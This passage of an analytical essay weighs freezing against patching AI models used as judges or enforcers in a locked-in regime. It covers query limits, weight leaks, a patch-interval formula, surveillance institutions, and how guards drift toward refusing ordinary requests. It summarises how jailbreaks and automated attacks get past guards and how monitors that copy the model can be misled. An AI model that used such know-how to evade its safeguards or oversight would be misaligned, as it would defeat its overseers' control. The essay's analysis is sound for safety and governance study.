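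Guards can drift toward refusing more ordinary requests because operators never want to lose old protection. Operators could guarantee that protection by keeping every past guard in service and blocking whatever any of them flags. If each guard wrongly refused 0.05% of ordinary requests, independently of the others, and the operators added one a month, the system would refuse about 5% of ordinary requests after 100 months and 45% after a century. Real guards would often flag the same requests, so the total would still grow, but more slowly.

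Changes to a guard already affect what people get from a model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that, because of an August update, biology questions sent users to a less capable model about 85% less often. Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless as a safety margin, which it can widen or narrow.

Setting the margin is ordinary product management in a company, but in MacAskill's regime whoever set it would have a great deal of power. An official who had the guard block complaints about the police could break the constitution without the enforcer ever detecting it. If the guard's rules were in ordinary language, as Anthropic's are, the enforcer could review each new rule before engineers trained the guard on it, but this wouldn't guarantee that the trained guard followed the rule exactly.

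Even so, drift in a guard is easier to undo than drift in a model. The founders' goals are in the model's weights, so the regime can throw away a bad guard and train another without losing those goals.

### Secret weights, query limits and spare models

Operators can also make attacks harder to find by keeping the weights secret. Attackers then have to practise on the live system, where the operators can watch them and limit their attempts.

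Cunningham and colleagues' results give a rough idea of what query limits can achieve. Testers found one high-risk weakness in 198,000 attempts on the final guard. At that rate, someone allowed 100 queries a day would need more than five years to find one, but someone with 100 accounts would need only about 20 days, so query limits depend on knowing who is asking. A judge that hears three cases a year is much safer, since attackers who submitted every case for a century would have about a 0.15% chance of finding a weakness. These estimates are loose because they rest on one find by a group of people with very different skills.

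AISI's automated attack shows why limits matter even when the system reveals little, because the only feedback the attack needs is whether the guard blocked each input. It also triggers many blocks before it succeeds. A guard that checks each request separately may miss this pattern, but an operator who reviews an account's whole history could spot it.

Operators can also switch among several frozen models that have the same goals. If they pick one of five at random for each case, an attack that works on only one of them succeeds a fifth of the time. An attacker who can resubmit the same case would still succeed after five tries on average. It may be better to keep four of the models in reserve and bring one out when attackers break the model in use.

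A reserve model helps only if it doesn't have the same weaknesses. Peng and colleagues tried their six jailbreak strategies on three models from different companies, and 17 of the 18 pairings of strategy and model had some success. The strategies adapt their wording to each model, so a particular prompt might not have worked on the others. But an attacker who had learned to break one model would have had a good start on the next. If the five models' goals turned out to differ, correcting that would require a patch.

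### After a leak

The plan to store copies of a frozen model on several continents protects it against loss but makes a leak more likely. If each site has a 0.1% chance of a leak each year, the chance of at least one leak in a century is about 10% with one site, 26% with three and 63% with ten. Encrypting the copies and dividing the key among the sites would help, but some computer has to hold the decrypted weights whenever the model runs.

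A stolen copy of a frozen model stays accurate for as long as the original is in use. If developers keep changing the model, a leak does less lasting damage because the copy gradually becomes a poorer guide to the current version.

Query limits lose most of their value once an attacker has stolen a copy of the model, because the attacker can make a million attempts on the copy and send the live system only the one that worked. Switching between models still gives some protection if the operators stored the others separately, although the attacker can use the stolen one to practise strategies that may work on the rest. If all five were stored together, switching achieves very little.

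If the model's weights leak, a separate guard can keep most of its value, provided it didn't leak too. The attacker can find inputs that mislead the model, but still has to get them past the guard on the live system, where query limits apply. A probe is more exposed, because anyone with the weights can compute the internal activity it reads, although the weights don't reveal the formula it applies. Operators can retrain both the guard and the probe after a leak without changing the model.

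## When to freeze and when to patch

Leaving a model frozen lets usable attacks build up, while patching it risks goal drift. How often to patch depends on which of these does more harm. The formula below is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented because nobody has measured the real ones.

### Balancing the two risks

Suppose attackers find r new attack families a year, and each usable one costs the operator c a year. A patch clears every known attack but has a chance q of causing goal drift, which costs D in total. If developers patch every τ years, the number of usable attacks climbs from zero just after a patch to rτ just before the next, so it averages rτ/2. The cost per year is then

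rcτ/2 + qD/τ.

Longer waits make attacks cost more and drift cost less. The total is lowest when the two costs are equal, which happens at

τ = √(2qD/(rc)).

If r is 4, c is 1, q is 0.001 and D is 1,000, the best interval is about 0.7 years, and the combined harm from the two risks is 2.8 a year. If D is 1,000,000 instead, the best interval is about 22 years and the harm is 89 a year. Because of the square root, drift that is a thousand times as harmful makes the best interval only about 32 times as long. Modest mistakes in choosing the interval also add little harm, since waiting twice as long as is best raises the total only 25% above the minimum.

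| Change to the example | Best interval if D = 1,000 | Best interval if D = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7 years | 22 years |
| A guard cuts the cost of each attack by 99% | 7 years | 224 years |
| Better tests cut the risk of drift by 90% | 0.2 years | 7 years |
| Attackers find 100 times as many attacks | 0.07 years | 2.2 years |
| Each patch clears only half of the usable attacks | 0.4 years | 13 years |

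Like the discovery model, the formula assumes perfect repairs, which makes patching look better than it is. But it also assumes that attackers never get faster, which favours long intervals. If r doubled every year, it would be about a thousand times higher after a decade, and the best interval would shrink from 22 years to about eight months.

### When never patching wins

A model that will retire soon may not need a patch. Over a working life of T years, a single patch halfway through prevents rcT²/4 in harm from attacks but adds qD in expected harm from drift. Never patching is therefore better if T is less than 2√(qD/(rc)). In the example, this threshold is one year with D = 1,000 and about 32 years with D = 1,000,000.

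Never patching can also be better than patching over an unlimited period if the harm from attacks has a ceiling. Ten working attacks may do hardly more harm than one if one is all an attacker needs. Suppose the operator loses 100 a year whenever at least one attack is usable, regardless of how many there are. With r = 4, attackers take three months on average to find a new attack after a patch, so a patch saves at most about 25. Patching is then well worth it if the expected drift cost is 1, but not if it is 1,000.

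Faster attackers now make patching less worthwhile, whereas in the table they made it more worthwhile. If attackers need only a day to find the next attack, each patch gives the operator only a day of safety but carries the same risk of drift. Developers therefore need to know both how quickly attackers find new attacks and whether an extra attack adds much harm.

### Waiting to see whether a patch is safe

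System administrators have long faced a similar choice. Beattie, Arnold and colleagues (2002), in *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime*, asked how long to wait before installing a patch that a software company has released. Their rule is to install it as soon as

p_fail × C_recover + C_install ≤ p_breach × C_breach.

Here p_fail is the chance that the patch is faulty, and p_breach is the chance of a break-in without it. The three costs are for recovering from a faulty patch, installing the patch, and recovering from a break-in. Over time, p_breach rises because attack tools spread, and p_fail falls because other people install the patch and report problems.

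Beattie and colleagues examined 136 entries in a public list of software flaws. Of the 112 that had patches, companies later revised or withdrew 20, or about 18%. Half of the faults in those patches emerged within 17.5 days, but one took 500 days. The researchers suggested installing patches after either 10 or 30 days, though they wanted more data because they had found only 20 faulty patches.

The 18% fault rate counts faults of any kind that somebody noticed, so it doesn't mean that q should be 0.18 instead of 0.001. A patch that subtly corrupts files for a year before anyone detects it is more worrying for a frozen model. The team mentions this case in passing and thought it could do more damage than a break-in.

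Waiting works for ordinary software because other customers try the patch first. The regime in MacAskill's example has only one judge. It could run the patched judge alongside the original without acting on the new rulings, but the judge hears only three cases a year. If a patch changed 1% of rulings, it would take 299 cases, or about a century, to have a 95% chance of seeing even one change. An enforcer that handles 200,000 requests a year would get through that many in about 13 hours. To test a patch to the judge, engineers would have to rely on old cases and invented ones.

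Models of patching in business also tend to leave out the system's goals. Ioannidis, Pym and Williams, for example, treat patch timing in large organisations as a trade-off between confidentiality (roughly, keeping secrets) and availability (keeping systems running). An AI judge could score perfectly on both while its idea of justice shifted.

### Damage that can't be undone

Operators can reset an exploited model and have the same judge they had before. A patch that causes drift changes the judge, and the new version may then help decide which later patches are acceptable. If it has become too harsh, it may reject a patch that would make it more lenient and approve one that would make it even harsher.

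D depends heavily on how long drift lasts. Suppose a drifted judge does 500 units of harm a year. If the regime notices and restores the original after two years, D is 1,000, and the regime should patch about every eight months. If nobody notices for 2,000 years, D is 1,000,000, and the regime should wait 22 years between patches. Frequent patching can therefore be reasonable if people store the original and actually check new versions against it.

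But a reset doesn't undo the effects of the judge's past decisions, such as a prisoner's execution or a faction's control of the army. We can include such harm by giving each usable attack a yearly chance h of causing a permanent loss P, which raises the attack's expected yearly harm from c to c + hP. If c is 1, h is 1 in 10,000 and P is 1,000,000, that harm rises from 1 to 101, and the best interval for D = 1,000,000 falls from 22 years to 2.2.

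If an exploit and a drift can do equally large permanent damage, the size of that damage hardly affects how often to patch. With P = D and both very large, the best interval between patches is close to √(2q/(rh)), which depends only on how often attackers find attacks and how likely patches and attacks are to cause the damage. High stakes therefore favour freezing a model only if drift is harder to reverse than anything an attacker could do.

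The value of D also depends on how much an institution cares about the distant future. When the lock-in report first appeared online in 2022, the economist Philip Trammell asked whether a world government might accept some risk of later drift in return for, say, ten times as much usable data storage in the meantime. Finnveden replied, in the discussion of Forethought's report, that such a government would be rich enough to afford the extra protection easily. He made an exception for a government that values the near future more than the distant future, or doesn't much mind the most likely kinds of drift. If the regime in the example discounted future harm by 5% a year, it would value the harm from permanent drift at only 10,000, and it should patch about every 2.2 years.

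### An institution that could watch everyone

The best way to make freezing safe would be to stop people from looking for attacks. If attackers found only one family of attacks in a thousand years, the best interval between patches with D = 1,000,000 would be about 1,400 years. Forethought's lock-in report describes an institution that might come close to stopping the search for attacks.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman assume that the institution has uncontested military and economic power and can make as many loyal AI systems as it likes. Those systems do all its essential work, including running the army and producing energy. Nobody could bring it down by going on strike or refusing to fight, so only active opposition could threaten it. To prevent that, it could assign a loyal AI system to watch each person.

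This might be affordable. In 2022, renting eight computer chips cost about $10 an hour, and together they probably matched or exceeded the computing power of a human brain. At that price, a watcher would cost about $88,000 a year per person. The report cites past falls in the price of computing of between 6-fold and 300-fold a decade. Even a tenfold fall each decade would cut the annual cost to about $88 per person after 30 years. According to the report, much less surveillance would probably be enough. The institution would mainly need to control powerful weapons and prevent unauthorised space travel.

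MacAskill suggests in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* that a future dictatorship might not need to watch its citizens, because most of them would probably be AI systems, which the regime could design to support it. He also thinks a government could reach this position gradually, using ten secure years to secure the next 20, and then the next 40.

A frozen judge would be much safer in such a world, but the regime would still have rivals in its early decades, when attackers could find the judge's easiest weaknesses. *AGI and Lock-in* also concedes that a watcher may not understand what a more capable AI system is doing, so the institution might have to stay at the forefront of AI or ban anything better. If it keeps its watchers frozen, it has to hold back everyone else's AI for as long as it is meant to last.

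*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run, because hackers and AI agents can attack from far away and a regime can't frighten an AI agent into confessing. This objection is weaker for an institution that controls all the world's computers than for a regime with rivals abroad. Such an institution would have more difficulty with people it trusts, copies of its AI models that it has lost, and members of the public who have ordinary business with it.

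#### Insiders

If officials prepare the cases the judge hears, they can mislead it without breaking into anything. The forum post *Mythos and AI enabled coups* argues that AI models with strong hacking skills reduce how many people a coup needs, and that plotters may try to infiltrate whoever controls access to the best models. Under MacAskill's regime, the equivalent target would be the office that briefs the judge or retrains its guard.

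The institution could replace those officials with AI systems, but it would then depend on all of them reasoning well. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, raised this problem in the 2022 discussion. He imagined a civilisation that has permanently committed itself to creating as much pleasure as possible. One of its AI systems finds an argument that a new design would produce twice as much pleasure from the same resources. The argument looks convincing, but it exploits a flaw in reasoning that most of the civilisation's AI systems share, and the design is actually good for something other than pleasure. Dai didn't see how anyone could build a filter to catch every argument of this kind.

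Finnveden broadly agreed. He suggested repeating the reasoning under many different conditions and having many people and AI systems review it, and he guessed that a competent civilisation aiming for correct answers would probably succeed. He thought a civilisation could manage the filter by being "unreasonably conservative", with most AI systems sticking to narrow jobs, a few working on technology, and none doing anything resembling philosophy, though he added that this approach seemed like a bad idea.

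That might protect a system that runs a power station. A judge has to decide what "peaceful assembly" means when most of the crowd are robots, which is hard to do without something like philosophy. Dai also pointed out that new technology often raises philosophical questions, so banning philosophy could hold back technology too. He thought what such stability would sacrifice mattered more than whether it was possible, since he wouldn't count a method as a success if it gave up 99% of the future's potential value.

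#### Leaked copies

An institution with a watcher for every person could probably catch anyone who practised attacks on a stolen copy of the judge. Cheaper surveillance that covers only weapons and spacecraft would miss someone doing this on an ordinary computer. The institution would therefore save less than Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman hope if it depended on a frozen model whose weights might leak. It would have to watch computers as closely as missiles, at least until it replaced the model.

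#### People with ordinary business

Monitoring is least useful when people are allowed to write to the model. If an AI model judges prisoners' appeals, for example, a monitor can see a prisoner drafting an appeal, but it may not be able to tell a misleading appeal from an honest one until the model has ruled. If the monitor is a copy of the model, an appeal that misleads the model will probably mislead the monitor too.

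People can also trigger a weakness by accident. If the public sends a million appeals a year and one in 100,000 happens to contain something that confuses the judge, the judge will make about ten mistakes a year even if nobody attacks it. The institution could stop accepting appeals, but it would then no longer be enforcing the same constitution. The lock-in report expects that an institution could prevent revolutions and still let people change things by voting, and voters would need some way to reach the system.

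### Whose loss counts

So far c has been the operator's loss, but a patch can also harm other people. MacAskill's regime would treat a forged order that frees a prisoner as a security breach. If the regime locked up that prisoner for criticising it, a patch that blocks the forgery harms the prisoner by removing a way out.

*Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Albert, Penney and colleagues, 2020) describes how an arms race might develop over facial recognition, which can't distinguish a masked protester from a masked bank robber. Protesters cover their faces, and the state adopts software that can recognise partly covered ones. The protesters then wear clothing, and later glasses, designed to confuse the software. The state strengthens the software again, and finally identifies people by their irises or the way they walk. Everyone ends up under closer surveillance, including people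 who never protested.

Security researchers often overlook this. *Adversarial for Good?* (Albert, Delano and colleagues, 2021) reviewed the social impact statements accompanying papers about attacks on machine learning at a major 2020 conference. Most of the researchers who wrote them assumed that making a system harder to attack is good whatever the system is for, and that attackers are in the wrong.

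The problem can also arise in democracies. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) examines six systems used under different kinds of government, including number-plate cameras, facial-recognition vans and predictive policing. It treats authoritarianism as a set of practices that can occur under any of these governments. It finds that many small, separate systems can contribute to authoritarian control as much as a central one can, and that they escape oversight because they are scattered. Splitting up a central enforcer might limit the damage from a single hack, as Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suspect, but it wouldn't necessarily make the people under it freer.

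Still, people living under a bad regime can't count on exploits to help them. Suppose that 99 of every 100 exploits get someone out of an unjust punishment, each doing the population 10 units of good, while the other lets an even worse faction take over the enforcer, doing 5,000 units of harm. The average exploit then does about 40 units of net harm. The balance depends on what the enforcer can do. If it can release prisoners but doesn't control the army, a takeover is much less dangerous, and most of its weaknesses may do more good than harm.

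Drift can likewise be good or bad. A patch that accidentally made a cruel enforcer more lenient would hurt the regime but help almost everyone else, though the next patch might make the enforcer crueller. Under a constitution that protects people's rights, citizens and government both have reason to fear drift. The two may still disagree about how often to patch, since citizens suffer most of the harm when a patched enforcer turns down honest appeals.

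### An enforcer, an adviser and a leaked model

The effect of these considerations varies widely between systems. The table applies the formula to three invented cases, all with q = 0.001 and c = 10.

| System | New attacks found per year (r) | Cost of drift (D) | Best interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public legal enforcer | 20 | 100,000 | 1 year |
| Sealed adviser | 0.01 | 1,000,000 | 141 years |
| Enforcer whose weights have leaked | 200 | 100,000 | 4 months |

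A public enforcer has to accept messages from everyone, so attackers get plenty of practice. D is lower here than for the adviser because people who lose unfairly will complain and engineers can compare thousands of rulings before and after a patch. If an updated guard blocked 99% of the harm from attacks without turning away honest appeals, the best interval would rise from one year to ten.

The best candidate for freezing is a sealed adviser, such as a model that answers three questions a year for a council on a computer with no outside connection. Outsiders can hardly test an attack on it, and the council would struggle to tell whether a patch had changed its goals. Developers should search hard for weaknesses before they freeze it, because they will learn little about it afterwards. The most likely attacker is a member of the council or its staff. Letting rival members brief separate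 copies would make it harder for one of them to control the information the adviser receives. The council could also keep the power to reject the adviser's answers, so that a misleading briefing couldn't do permanent harm on its own.

Once the enforcer's weights have leaked, freezing becomes much harder to justify. The first patch after the leak is probably more useful than later ones because it puts the stolen copy out of date, though attackers may be able to adapt what they learned from that copy. The operators should keep the original after they stop using it in public. It can still help them check whether patches have changed the enforcer's goals, as long as attackers can't choose what it reads.

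A leak could also help the people the enforcer judges. Albert, Penney and colleagues note that when a company uses a secret model to decide who gets credit, extracting the model may be one of the only ways to learn whether it discriminates by race or gender. A defence lawyer with a copy of the enforcer could change only the defendant's ethnicity in a case file and see whether the ruling changed. If the operators then patched the enforcer, the lawyer would no longer know whether the result applied to the version deciding the client's case.
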